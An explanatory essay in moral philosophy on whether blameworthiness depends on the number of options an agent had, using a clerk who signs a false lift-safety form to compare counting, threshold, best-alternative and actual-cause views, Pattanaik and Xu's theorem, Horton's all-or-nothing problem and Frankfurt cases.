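# Whether blameworthiness depends on how many options an agent had

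## What blame, options and degrees mean

Blameworthiness means deserving blame, or being a fitting target of it, for something one did or failed to do. It comes in degrees and seems closely tied to choice. People accused of wrongdoing often reply that they had no other option, and if that is true, the accuser usually relents. Accusers often point out how many ways the wrongdoer could have avoided the wrong. Together, these habits suggest that the more options a person had, the more blame she deserves for choosing badly.

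Having more options may make a person more blameworthy, or it may only seem to, because someone with twenty options is more likely than someone with two to have had a good one that was easy to take. The number of options and the quality of the best one usually rise together, so ordinary cases rarely show which matters. Some philosophers think neither does, and that blame depends on what moved the person to act, regardless of what else she could have done.

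### The clerk

A clerk works for a company that maintains lifts. In front of her is a form stating that an engineer tested the brakes of a certain lift last week. No engineer did, and she knows it. Her manager wants her signature by the end of the day, and she signs. Her situation comes in four versions:

- Version 1: she has no alternative. She is unable to do anything but sign.
- Version 2: she could refuse, and her manager would dismiss her for it.
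- Version 3: she could refuse and lose her job, but she could also make an anonymous call to the safety inspector. The call would take a few minutes, cost her almost nothing, and stop the form before anyone needed her signature.
- Version 4: there is no anonymous line. She could refuse as in version 2, and she has ten further ways of refusing (by letter, at the staff meeting, by walking out, and so on), each of which would also cost her the job.

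The rest of the story is the same in every version. The lift is just as dangerous, and keeping her job would not make signing right. She knows about every alternative she has, and she signs because she wants to get home and does not much care what happens to the passengers. A clerk who signed out of fear for her job would be more sympathetic, but that fear makes sense in version 2 and very little in version 3, so the versions would differ in motive as well as in options. The story does not yet specify what closes off her alternatives in version 1.

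### Blameworthiness and its neighbours

Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, locate the core of blame in an aversive attitude toward a person, based on the judgement that she is blameworthy. This attitude typically leads to resentment, reproach and demands, but it need not. So a person can be blameworthy when nobody blames her, and even when nobody should because the blame would backfire or be hypocritical. For example, the clerk may deserve reproach for her signature even though her manager, who asked for it, is in no position to reproach her.

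English also has a looser use of "blame", for mere causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for a wrecked harbour and a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase. Only agents can deserve the kind of blame that people give up when they forgive, and an agent who causes a harm does not always deserve it. In an example from the Encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is blameworthy for it. An office junior who files the clerk's form with no reason to suspect it is in much the same position.

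Legal liability and blameworthiness overlap but are not the same. Criminal courts, like moral critics, consider whether the accused had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the act, but courts hold everyone to a common standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes an emotionally disturbed man who is compelled to kill by a mild provocation. A reasonable person would have ignored the provocation, so a court convicts him of murder rather than manslaughter, even if a moral critic would make allowance for how his disturbance narrowed his alternatives.

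Wrongness is the easiest of these neighbours to confuse with blameworthiness, since most blame is for wrongs. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, keeps the two apart with a formula that follows Robert Nozick and David Brink:

B ∝ D, where D = W × R

W is how serious the wrong is, and R is how responsible the person is for it, from 0 (a full excuse) to 1 (full responsibility). Their product, D, is the basis of what the person deserves, and B, the fitting degree of blame, is proportional to D. A murderer deserves more blame than a petty thief with equal control over his actions because W is larger, and an adult deserves more than a juvenile who commits the same offence because R is larger. Tiffany does not think anyone can compute blame this way, and allows that desert may fix only a rough range.

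The formula, though rough, helps show where the dispute about options lies. If the clerk commits the same wrong in every version, W stays the same, and any difference her options make must come through R. But the wrong may not be the same in every version. If the consequences of refusing were bad enough, signing might not be wrong at all. She would then have a justification, which denies the wrong, rather than an excuse, which admits the wrong but denies or reduces responsibility for it. Tiffany notes that legal theorists disagree about which of the two a person has when she acts under a threat.

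### Degree and scope

Calling one person "more blameworthy" than another can mean that the reasons for blaming her are weightier or that a harsher response to her would be fitting. Tiffany takes this distinction from Robert Hartman and Justin Coates and uses the phrase in the second sense, as this report does.

People can also confuse how blameworthy someone is with how many things she is to blame for. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman calls these the degree and the scope of responsibility. He uses the distinction to deal with luck, and holds that degree "counts for everything, scope for nothing". Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, illustrates the distinction with two assassins. Marry takes careful aim at Fred, shoots, and kills him. Harry aims and shoots in the same way, with the same intentions, but a bird flies into the bullet's path and Fred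 is unharmed. For Zimmerman, only Marry is to blame for a death, but the two are equally blameworthy, since a bird should not make anyone a better person.

Swenson, in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, sides with Zimmerman, but others who also rely on the distinction between degree and scope find the position unstable. Andrew Khoury argues that if luck cannot affect degree, it should not affect scope either, so Marry and Harry are both responsible only for what they willed. Tiffany argues instead that a killing is a worse wrong than a failed attempt, so the death raises W and with it the degree of blame. Rolffs distinguishes internal responsibility, for what people will, from external responsibility, for their actions and the results, and gives each its own degree and scope.

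The clerk may be to blame for more things if the lift falls and injures two passengers than if it runs safely until somebody really tests the brakes. Having more options might also widen the scope of her blame. In version 4 she leaves eleven ways of refusing untried, and a determined critic could hold all eleven omissions against her. But adding charges doesn't make her more blameworthy for any one of them, and the dispute about the number of options is about degree of blame.

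A separate question is whether responsibility itself comes in degrees or only blameworthiness does. According to the philosophers Coates and Swenson, theorists such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold that an agent either reaches or does not, and let blameworthiness vary above it. But Coates and Swenson think that agents above the threshold can also be more or less responsible.

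### Excuses and exemptions

An excuse clears a responsible agent of blame for one act, while an exemption puts an agent beyond blame, permanently or for a time. P. F. Strawson drew the contrast in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), and Gary Watson supplied the now standard terms. Strawson starts from how much people care about others' attitudes toward them. Someone who treads on your foot by accident hurts you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but only contempt warrants full resentment, because resentment involves a demand for due regard. A person with an excuse of this kind shows that she did not flout that demand, even if she seemed to. Nobody can reasonably make the demand of an exempt agent (young children and non-human animals are the usual examples), and Strawson says people view such an agent as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

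If a forged test report had fooled the clerk, she would have an excuse for signing, but her colleagues could still hold her to account for what she did the next day. A four-year-old who scrawled on the form would not need an excuse, because no one would blame a child that young.

Excuses can also be partial, which is why R in Tiffany's formula can take values between 0 and 1. *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) connects excuses with fairness, holding that excusing conditions limit how far blame is an appropriate response to someone who did act wrongly. "I had no choice" looks like an excuse because it concerns one act, and the speaker isn't claiming to be someone who can never be responsible for what they do.

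### What counts as an option

An option is a course of action the agent is able to take in the situation, including the one she takes. An alternative is any other option. The clerk therefore has one option in version 1, two in version 2, three in version 3 and twelve in version 4.

"Able to take" is stronger than "possible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on alternative possibilities gives the example of a skydiver who has jumped from her plane. It is logically possible for her to float in midair, but she is not able to. Whether someone has an alternative also depends on what they can do, whatever they believe about it. In the same entry, Fred feels sure he can resist a cigarette but cannot, so he has no alternative. His sister Fanny has one, because she could have resisted with a bit of effort, though she feels too weak to.

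This definition is harder to apply when refusing would have serious consequences. Suppose a mugger demands a man's money or his life, and the man hands over his wallet. In one sense he clearly could have refused, since he controlled his arm and knew what refusing involved. In another sense he could not, given that he is rational and values his life far above the money. The encyclopedia entry finds no clear answer, because people mean different things by "could" in different contexts. Similarly, many people in the clerk's place in version 2 of her story would say they had no choice. The definition used here still counts refusing as one of her options and treats the consequences of refusing as a separate matter, so that the number of options is not confused with their quality.

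A more general worry is that no one has alternatives at all. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event. In Peter van Inwagen's classic argument that this threatens alternatives, what happened before we were born and the laws of nature are not up to us, so if our acts follow from them, our acts are not up to us either. On that argument, if determinism is true, no clerk who signed could have refused, just as in version 1. Compatibilists think free will and moral responsibility are compatible with determinism. Some of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral responsibility explains, hold that the clerk has an alternative as long as she would have refused had she chosen to. Others hold that responsibility never required alternatives. The four versions can be compared without settling this dispute, because in the everyday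 sense of "could", the clerk could refuse in version 2 and could not in version 1.

### Four rival claims

The counting claim, which everyday talk suggests, is that the more options an agent had, the more blameworthy she is for a wrong choice, other things equal. It implies that the clerk deserves more blame in version 4 than in version 2, since the only difference is ten extra refusals just like the first. Version 3 is less clear-cut. It has far fewer options than version 4, so on number alone she deserves less blame in version 3, but one of those options requires little sacrifice, and a defender of the counting claim could let that matter too.

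On the threshold claim, blame requires at least one suitable alternative, and further ones add nothing. (On the closely related principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done something else.) The clerk is then blameless in version 1, and whether she is blameworthy in the other three versions depends on what counts as "suitable". If refusing and losing her job is a suitable alternative, she is equally blameworthy in all three. If it is not, the anonymous call is the only suitable alternative in any version, and she is blameless in version 4 even though she has eleven alternatives there.

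The best-alternative claim makes blame depend on how good the agent's best alternative was and how easy it was to take. On this claim, the clerk is most blameworthy in version 3. She is equally blameworthy in versions 2 and 4, because ten more ways of losing her job don't improve her best alternative. In version 1 she has no alternative, so the claim most naturally implies that she is not blameworthy.

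According to the actual-causes claim, blame depends on what actually produced the act, not on what else the agent could have done. The clerk signs out of indifference to the passengers in all four versions, so the claim implies that she is equally blameworthy in each, including version 1, where she could do nothing else. This holds only if whatever closed off her alternatives in version 1 played no part in her signing. If a compulsion drove her to sign, a defender of the claim could excuse her, because the compulsion would be among the actual causes. Many defenders also care about the capacities behind an act, above all reasons-responsiveness, which is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act on them.

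| Claim | Version 1: no alternative | Version 2: refuse and lose the job | Version 3: an anonymous call as well | Version 4: eleven costly refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Least blame | More | More again | Most, on number alone |
| Threshold, if a costly refusal is suitable | None | Full | Full | Full |
| Threshold, if it is not | None | None | Full | None |
| Best-alternative | None | Some | Most | Same as version 2 |
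| Actual-causes | Same as the others, if the block plays no part | Same | Same | Same |

The claims conflict only if they answer the same question. A person could think, for instance, that actual causes determine whether the clerk is blameworthy at all, and that the clerk's best alternative determines how blameworthy the clerk is.

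## Counting options

The counting claim requires an agent's options to have a definite number, and it isn't obvious that they do. Version 4 gives the clerk eleven ways of refusing, but only because the story divides her possible acts that way. We could split refusing by letter into typed and handwritten letters, then split the handwritten letters by ink colour, and the total would grow although her situation stayed the same. We could also group all the refusals together, which would leave her with two options, signing and not signing. And if she can combine refusals, say by sending a letter and walking out, eleven ways become 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047.

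Philosophers call this the problem of individuating options, which means deciding whether two descriptions pick out one option or two. It does little harm to the rival claims. The threshold claim depends only on whether the agent had any alternative, and dividing the other options more finely doesn't change how good the best alternative was. But if blame rises with the number of options, and each colour of ink on the clerk's desk adds an option, then each colour also adds to her blame. A defender of the counting claim therefore has to say which differences between acts make them separate options.

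### A theorem about freedom of choice

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked when one set of options gives a person more freedom of choice than another. They proved that counting the options, which they call the "naive principle", is the only ranking method that satisfies three plausible axioms.

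Let A and B be sets of options drawn from some finite stock. Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers strictly more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same. The ranking has to be transitive, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ C together give A ≽ C. In the form that Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives them, the axioms are:

- No choice: {x} ~ {y}, for any x and y. People with a single option all have the same freedom, whatever the option is.
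- Some choice: {x, y} ≻ {x}, if x and y are different. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets, or taking it away again, leaves their ranking as it was.

Comparing {a, b} with {c, d}, where all four options are different, shows how counting follows. The no-choice axiom gives {a} ~ {c} and {b} ~ {d}. Adding b to both sides of the first gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}, and adding c to both sides of the second gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}, so {a, b} ~ {c, d}. The same steps work for larger sets, so any two sets of equal size tie.

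For sets of unequal size, the proof starts from {x, y} ≻ {x}. Adding the same options to both sides keeps the larger set strictly ahead, so one more option always means more freedom. If A has more members than B, then A has a proper subset C that is the same size as B. Since A ≻ C and C ~ B, it follows that A ≻ B. The result is that A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A.

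Foster tests how much each axiom contributes by weakening them in turn. If a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, and independence covers adding an option but not removing one, the remaining rankings count options up to some ceiling k and ignore the rest. With k = 1, extra options make no difference. With k = 2, it matters only whether a person has any choice, which has the same form as the threshold claim about blame. Full counting is the case where the ceiling is never reached. Foster also shows that if the person's preferences are known, a different set of axioms leads to ranking sets by their best member alone, which is close to the best-alternative claim.

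So the theorem does not independently support counting, and it is about freedom. Applying it to blame would require the axioms to hold for blame too, and Independence does not. Suppose one clerk can only refuse and lose her job, and another can only make the anonymous call. Neither can do wrong, so neither is blameworthy. Now suppose each also has the option of signing, and both sign. If Independence held for blame, their blame would still be equal. But the second clerk could have made a phone call instead, while the first would have had to lose her livelihood, so anyone who finds version 3 worse than version 2 will think the second clerk more blameworthy.

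### Near-duplicates, and whether value matters

The best-known objection to counting concerns options that hardly differ. Pattanaik and Xu raised it themselves, as Basteck and Lojkine (2025) point out in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*. If someone who can travel only in a blue car is also offered a red one, then by the theorem the red car adds as much to her freedom as a train would, since either takes her from one option to two. Most people would say the train adds more.

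The obvious fix is to count only options that differ in some relevant way. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a separate measure of how similar options are. Basteck and Lojkine instead derive similarity from preferences. They count two outcomes as one for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. This suits their purpose of comparing voting rules and ways of allocating goods, but it still divides options too finely for judging blame. Because a person might dread the telephone, refusing by telephone and refusing by letter remain two options, yet having both seems unlikely to affect how much blame the clerk deserves.

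A rule better suited to blame would count two alternatives as one if they avoid the wrong equally well and demand the same of the agent. The eleven refusals in version 4 would then count as one, leaving the clerk with as many alternatives as she had in version 2. This is a problem for the counting claim because nobody can apply the rule without first working out what each alternative would achieve and demand of the agent, and by then they already know which alternative is best.

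The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects to counting on broader grounds. A choice among three dreadful things gives a person less freedom than a choice among three excellent ones. Sen cares about what he calls capability, which Foster describes as people's real freedom to achieve the "beings and doings" they value and have reason to value. This freedom depends on more than the best option available. Foster gives the example of Jill, who would choose civil engineering over any other career. If society closed every other career to her, she would have the same job but less opportunity than someone who picked engineering from a wide range.

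The political philosopher Ian Carter replies that Sen's approach conflates how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom is worth. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do, so we need a way of measuring it that doesn't depend on their value. He proposes measuring the extent, in physical space and time, of the actions open to the person. This helps with individuation, because extent doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the acts, just as the area of a field doesn't depend on how many plots it contains.

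Carter may well be right about freedom, but that would not help the counting claim much, because the extent of an option in space and time is a poor guide to blame. Walking out of the building takes up far more space and time than making a short phone call, yet it is the option of phoning that makes the clerk's signature look worse. Jill's case gives a reason to care about the range of options when asking how well someone's life is going, but that reason doesn't obviously apply when asking how badly someone behaved.

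### Adding one option at a time

Go back to version 2, where the clerk can sign or can refuse and lose her job, and add a single option.

Suppose first that the added option is a duplicate: she could also refuse by telephone, and her manager would dismiss her just the same. She now has three options, but she can still truthfully say anything in her own defence that she could have said before. A defender of the counting claim might answer that ignoring eleven chances to refuse is worse than ignoring one. This does seem right if the chances come one after another and she decides again to sign every morning for eleven days, because her persistence may well count against her. But she shows no such persistence if she has eleven ways of refusing at the same moment and decides only once.

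The added option could instead be a worse act. The clerk could have signed and also entered false test results for three other lifts, but she only signed. Her options have again gone from two to three, yet it would be bizarre to blame her more for signing because she could have endangered more people. If anything, a lenient critic might think slightly better of her for stopping where she did, which is the opposite of what the counting claim implies.

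The anonymous call from version 3 is different because, once she has that option, she can no longer say that avoiding the wrong would mean losing her job. A defender of the best-alternative claim will therefore blame her more, while a defender of the actual-causes claim will not. But neither thinks that the number of options matters. If she had a second anonymous line, as quick and reliable as the first, both would say that it didn't change how blameworthy she is.

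Finally, the clerk might have an option she could not have known about. Suppose the company's software sends a form to an outside auditor if an employee holds down a certain key combination, and nobody has ever told her. She can press those keys, so by the definition used here she has another option, but she is no more to blame for failing to use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats knowledge as a condition on responsibility distinct from control, while noting that some philosophers make it part of control. On either view, the hidden keys don't count against her. Much of the literature on this condition asks whether a blameworthy person must know that she is doing wrong, but the clerk knows that and is only unaware of a way out. The case would be different if the company had sent her the instructions and she had deleted them unread,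 because her ignorance might then be her own fault.

Each case adds one option, but the agent becomes more blameworthy in at most one of them. Any increase there is because the new option is good and requires little of the agent.

### Number as evidence

The number of options a person had can still be useful evidence, because often we don't know what the options were like. If all I've heard is that someone had ten other things she could have done, I can reasonably suspect that at least one of them was acceptable, meaning good enough and easy enough that she ought to have taken it.

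Suppose each alternative has a probability p of being acceptable, independently of the others. All n of them are unacceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one is acceptable is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3:

| Number of alternatives | Chance that at least one is acceptable | Amount added by the last alternative | Chance of finding one if she can examine only three |
|---|---|---|---|
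| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

Going from one alternative to two makes a real difference, but going from nine to ten makes almost none. So even if the number of alternatives is treated as evidence of blameworthiness, it can't support the claim that someone with forty alternatives is much more blameworthy than someone with twenty.

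Foster describes a similar result about freedom. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed valuing a set of options by how good its best option would be under each preference the person might turn out to have, weighted by the probability of that preference. If every possible preference is equally likely, this method can reduce to counting the options. Counting can therefore be a sensible way to judge a set of options when one has no idea which of them are good.

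The argument depends heavily, though, on the assumption that each alternative's acceptability is independent of the others'. In version 4 every refusal leads to the same dismissal, so if one is unacceptable they all are. The chance that at least one is acceptable is then 0.3 whether the clerk has one way of refusing or eleven. Near-duplicates are a problem here too, since a list of alternatives is good evidence only to the extent that its items differ. Once we know what the clerk would have lost and achieved by choosing each alternative, the number of alternatives gives us no further evidence about whether she had an acceptable one.

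A long list can even favour the accused, because it can make the right option harder to find. Foster notes in passing that larger sets are better only if the drawbacks of deciding among more options don't outweigh the benefits. If the clerk has time to examine only three alternatives before the end of the day, her chance of finding an acceptable one stops rising at 0.66, as the last column shows. If exactly one alternative is acceptable and she has no clue which, her chance falls as the list grows, from certainty with three alternatives to 0.3 with ten. She may still be to blame for not looking harder, but telling her she had ten other options is then a weaker reproach than telling her she had three.

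### When one more option makes an act wrong

In all of these cases, signing was wrong from the start, and the new option affected at most how blameworthy the clerk was for signing. Joe Horton's 2017 paper "The All or Nothing Problem" presents a puzzle in which adding an option seems to make a permissible act wrong.

Two children are about to die, and you have three options: do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. It seems permissible to do nothing, since people aren't usually morally required to give up their arms. It seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other with no further sacrifice. But if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than just one. That is hard to accept because, as Horton says, the best moral view surely wouldn't discourage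 anyone from saving the one child.

If the agent can only save one child or do nothing, both acts are permissible, and saving the child is heroic. If she can also save both children, doing nothing is still permissible, but saving only one is wrong. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, identifies the principle this violates as a version of "expansion consistency". It requires that if two acts are both permissible when they are the only ones available, then after a third option is added, either both are still permissible or neither is. An added option can therefore change what an agent is open to blame for, by changing whether she acts wrongly. This depends on what the added option is, not on how many options there are. If the third option were to save the same child by a different route at the same cost, saving her by the original route would still be heroic.

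Horton's own solution depends on what the agent is willing to do. If you are unwilling to give up your arms for either child, you may do nothing. If you are willing to do it for one, you can no longer cite the loss of your arms as a reason against saving both, so you ought to save both, and if you don't, you ought to save one. Pummer raises two objections. First, no one who makes a sacrifice to help others would go beyond duty, because being willing to make it would already make it a duty. Second, if two people do nothing, one willing to make the sacrifice but torn and the other never willing, Horton's view implies that only the torn one acts wrongly, which seems too lenient on the other. Wang (2024), in *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, adds that willingness is an unstable basis for duty, since regret can erode it halfway through a rescue.

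Pummer instead rejects the inference from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you aren't going to save both, save neither". He tests it on a more extreme case, in which pressing one button saves a hundred children, and pressing another saves the same hundred and also saves a different child from losing a foot. Either button drops you into a pit of burning coals. Doing nothing is permissible, and pressing the first button is wrong. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to save the foot that she must let the hundred die. Pummer concludes that there must be conditional permissions. If you aren't going to do the best thing, you may do the next best, although you may also do nothing. With three children to save for the same sacrifice, you ought to save all three or none, but if you aren't going to save three, you may save two.

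Wang objects that Pummer's permission doesn't cover every such case. Suppose that by sacrificing your fingers you could either relieve a hundred children of severe finger pain, or relieve their pain and also save another child's life. Relieving only the pain is wrong. Wang thinks it is also no better than keeping your fingers, so it isn't the "next best" thing and Pummer's permission doesn't cover it. But it still seems that you may relieve the pain if you aren't going to save the life.

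Wang surveys other philosophers who reject different parts of the puzzle. Daniel Muñoz separates reasons that require an act from reasons that justify not doing it. The loss of your arms can justify saving nobody, but it can't justify saving one child instead of two, because you lose your arms either way. Douglas Portmore denies that there is more reason to save one child than to save none. Jeff McMahan holds that saving only one is wrong and yet permissible. Wang defends a version of this view, on which you owe something to each child in peril, and fulfilling what you owe to one can be permissible even when it is wrong to stop there. Pummer finds it difficult to see how an act could be both wrong and permissible. Jin goes further than McMahan and denies that saving only one child is wrong.

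Edward (2022), in a short draft titled *The flowchart solution to the all-or-nothing problem*, replaces the three options with two successive choices. In his version the children are drowning, and the danger lies in taking the boat out. You first choose whether to attempt a rescue and then, if you do, whether to save one child or two. On this account, you may stay on the beach, but once you are out in the boat you should save both children. This description is natural when the danger comes first. It is less natural when a single press of a button settles both how many children live and whether you lose your arms, because you never reach a point where you have already lost your arms and only have to decide how many children to save.

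## Whether blame requires any alternative

Once the clerk has one way of refusing, adding a duplicate of it makes no difference to her blame. The step from one option to two looks more important. In version 1 she can only sign, and many people would excuse her for that reason. They rely on the principle of alternative possibilities, which makes the ability to do otherwise a condition of moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most Greek, medieval and early modern philosophers presupposed it, though the Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas and Hobbes did not, and until about 1970 both sides in the dispute over determinism usually took it for granted. If the principle is true, the counting claim is right at least about agents with a single option, who are never to blame.

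The principle needs one qualification. Tom, who becomes violent when drunk, gets drunk and can't help punching someone, but people still blame him because he could have stayed sober. Defenders of the principle therefore accept an earlier alternative, provided that the earlier choice helped produce the person's state of mind when they acted. To avoid this complication, suppose that nothing the clerk did in the past explains why she can't refuse.

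### Arguments for the principle

Many everyday judgements fit the principle. People blame a shoplifter less when they learn that he could not resist stealing, and they don't blame someone who acts under hypnosis. But agents like these usually also lack something else, such as the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and that could be what excuses them. The lack of alternatives might only accompany the real excuse, much as having many options often accompanies having a good option, so defenders of the principle need more than a list of such cases to support it.

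One argument appeals to fairness:

1. A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would be fair to blame her for it.
2. It is not fair to blame a person for an act she could not avoid.
3. So a person is blameworthy for an act only if she could have avoided it.

The argument's second premise comes close to repeating its conclusion, because anyone who doubts that blame requires alternatives will also doubt that fair blame requires them. The clerk signed because she didn't care about the passengers, and it isn't obvious that they would treat her unfairly by resenting her indifference.

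A second argument starts from the idea, often associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can". It would be good if you ended world hunger, but you have no duty to, because you can't. Applied to the clerk, the argument runs:

1. If the clerk is blameworthy for signing, she ought not to have signed.
2. If she ought not to have signed, she could have refrained from signing.
3. So if she is blameworthy for signing, she could have refrained.

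This argument is harder to dismiss because neither premise mentions both blame and alternatives. Some philosophers, including Justin Capes, reject the first premise, that people are blameworthy only if they have done wrong. A nurse who gives a patient what she takes to be poison seems blameworthy even if the bottle turns out to hold the right medicine. A defender can reply that she did wrong by trying to poison him. The second premise, that people do wrong only if they could have done otherwise, is an instance of "ought implies can" and is only as secure as that principle. Even if both premises hold, the argument covers only blame. A person who does something praiseworthy has done what she ought to, so "ought implies can" does not imply that she could have done anything else.

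David Widerker, for many years a leading defender of the principle, thinks that blaming someone involves expecting them to have acted differently, and that this expectation is unreasonable if they couldn't have. He asks what the blamer would have had the person do instead. Suppose Trent coughs loudly during Maggie's lecture because an insect has flown into his mouth. If Maggie reproaches him, he can ask her that question, and she has no satisfactory answer.

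### Frankfurt's case

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He noticed that in the usual examples, such as hypnosis, the same thing both removes the person's alternatives and produces the act. To find out which of these excuses the person, he looked for a case in which something makes an act unavoidable without helping to produce it.

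Frankfurt builds up to his counterexample through several cases, each about a man called Jones. In the first three, Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The first Jones always sticks to his decisions. The threat has no effect on him, so he is responsible, but it doesn't take away his alternatives either. The second panics, forgets his decision and acts purely out of fear, so he isn't responsible. The third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. Critics can object that the third Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty, just as the clerk in version 2 could have refused and lost her job.

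The fourth Jones is the one who made the paper famous:

1. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but would rather not interfere.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide on something else, Black will make him decide on the act and perform it.
3. Jones decides on the act for reasons of his own, and performs it.
4. Black does nothing.

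Frankfurt leaves Black's method open. It could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain, and readers may choose whatever they think would remove his alternatives. A machine or a natural process could take Black's place. In the version by John Martin Fischer that later writers often use, Black is a neurosurgeon who has put a device in Jones's brain, and the act is Jones's vote.

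Frankfurt concludes that Jones bears "precisely the same moral responsibility" as he would have borne without Black, because Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Jones's lack of alternatives therefore does not help explain what he did, and Frankfurt sees no reason to consider it when judging him.

Frankfurt concludes from this case only that "she could not have done otherwise" does not by itself imply "she is not responsible". Coercion and compulsion can still excuse people, but they do so because they help produce the act. The case also does not show on its own that determinism is compatible with responsibility, because under determinism the causes that rule out alternatives also produce the act. As a replacement principle, Frankfurt proposes that a person is not responsible for what she did if she did it *only* because she could not have done otherwise. He includes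 "only" so that someone who does what she really wants to do can be responsible even if she also had to do it.

Suppose that in version 1 the clerk has no alternative because her manager has secretly had a device put in her brain that will make her sign if she is about to decide against it. She signs because she wants to get home, and the device stays idle. Compare her with a clerk who wants to refuse but signs because a hypnotist has planted an irresistible urge in her. Both have one option. If Frankfurt is right, the first clerk is blameworthy and the second isn't, so the number of options can't explain the difference.

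A Frankfurt case is a story in which an unused back-up removes someone's alternatives without affecting why she acts. Such cases can be quite ordinary, though some critics complain that they are too strange to teach us anything about ordinary blame. For example, Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner driver, Sally, who steers to the right in a car with dual controls. If she had started to steer anywhere else, the instructor would have turned the car to the right himself. Other critics say that Jones keeps a general ability to vote for either party, just as a man stranded in the wilderness, with no car for miles around, still knows how to drive. That is true, but a general ability is not an option, since the stranded man still cannot drive away.

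### Whether a small alternative remains

Defenders of the principle have looked for alternatives that Jones still has in Frankfurt cases. Since Black is waiting for a sign that Jones will decide the wrong way, perhaps Jones could have shown that sign. Or perhaps Jones could have avoided voting *on his own*, because if Black had stepped in, Jones would still have voted as Black wished, but not on his own. Fischer calls these small alternatives "flickers of freedom".

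Fischer and Derk Pereboom reply that the alternative has to be robust, not just a flicker, meaning that Jones could have taken it and would have avoided blame by taking it. Jones would have been blameless for the vote if Black had forced it on him, but not because of anything Jones had done. It is hard to see how the possibility of being forced could make him responsible for what he did on his own.

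Some defenders of flickers accept that these alternatives are not robust but say they still matter, because they indicate that nothing determined Jones's act. This treats the alternative as a sign of what responsibility requires and gives up the idea that Jones is responsible *because* he could have done something else. Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, among others, have defended bolder versions. One is that even if Black takes over, Jones has refrained from making the choice he actually made, and refraining can count as doing something. Whether that is enough depends on how much control a person must have over what he refrains from. Jones has never heard of Black, so he cannot plan to avoid voting of his own accord.

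The search for leftover alternatives shows that the original principle is too weak, because any alternative at all would satisfy it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a thief named Kurt might have been able to sit down and whistle instead of stealing, but this wouldn't explain why he is to blame if whistling never crossed his mind and had nothing to do with his situation. Michael McKenna therefore considers a stricter principle, which requires an alternative that was in the agent's control, less bad than what she did, and reasonable for her to consider from her own point of view. These conditions partly specify what "suitable" means in the threshold claim. Signing in green ink would fail the second condition, and the secret key combination that alerts an auditor would fail the third.

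McKenna argues that even this principle fails in a Frankfurt case that blocks every significant alternative but leaves plenty of insignificant ones open. The clerk's device could prevent her from refusing but let her choose among forty pens. She would then have forty options, but it would be odd to think her more or less blameworthy than a clerk with the same device and one pen.

### The dilemma about the device

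A more damaging objection concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to do. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face has always twitched before he decided one way and never before he decided the other, so Black can watch for the twitch. Robert Kane, Widerker and Carl Ginet each developed a dilemma from this reliance on a sign. Suppose Black sees the sign that Jones will do what Black wants. Jones's decision is either determined, by the sign or by something that goes with it, or not determined at all.

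If an earlier cause determines Jones's decision, libertarians, who believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, won't agree that he is responsible, and Frankfurt can't simply assume that he is. If nothing determines the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after Black had chosen not to intervene, which would have been a robust alternative. A counterexample to the principle requires Jones to be both clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives, and he isn't both in either case.

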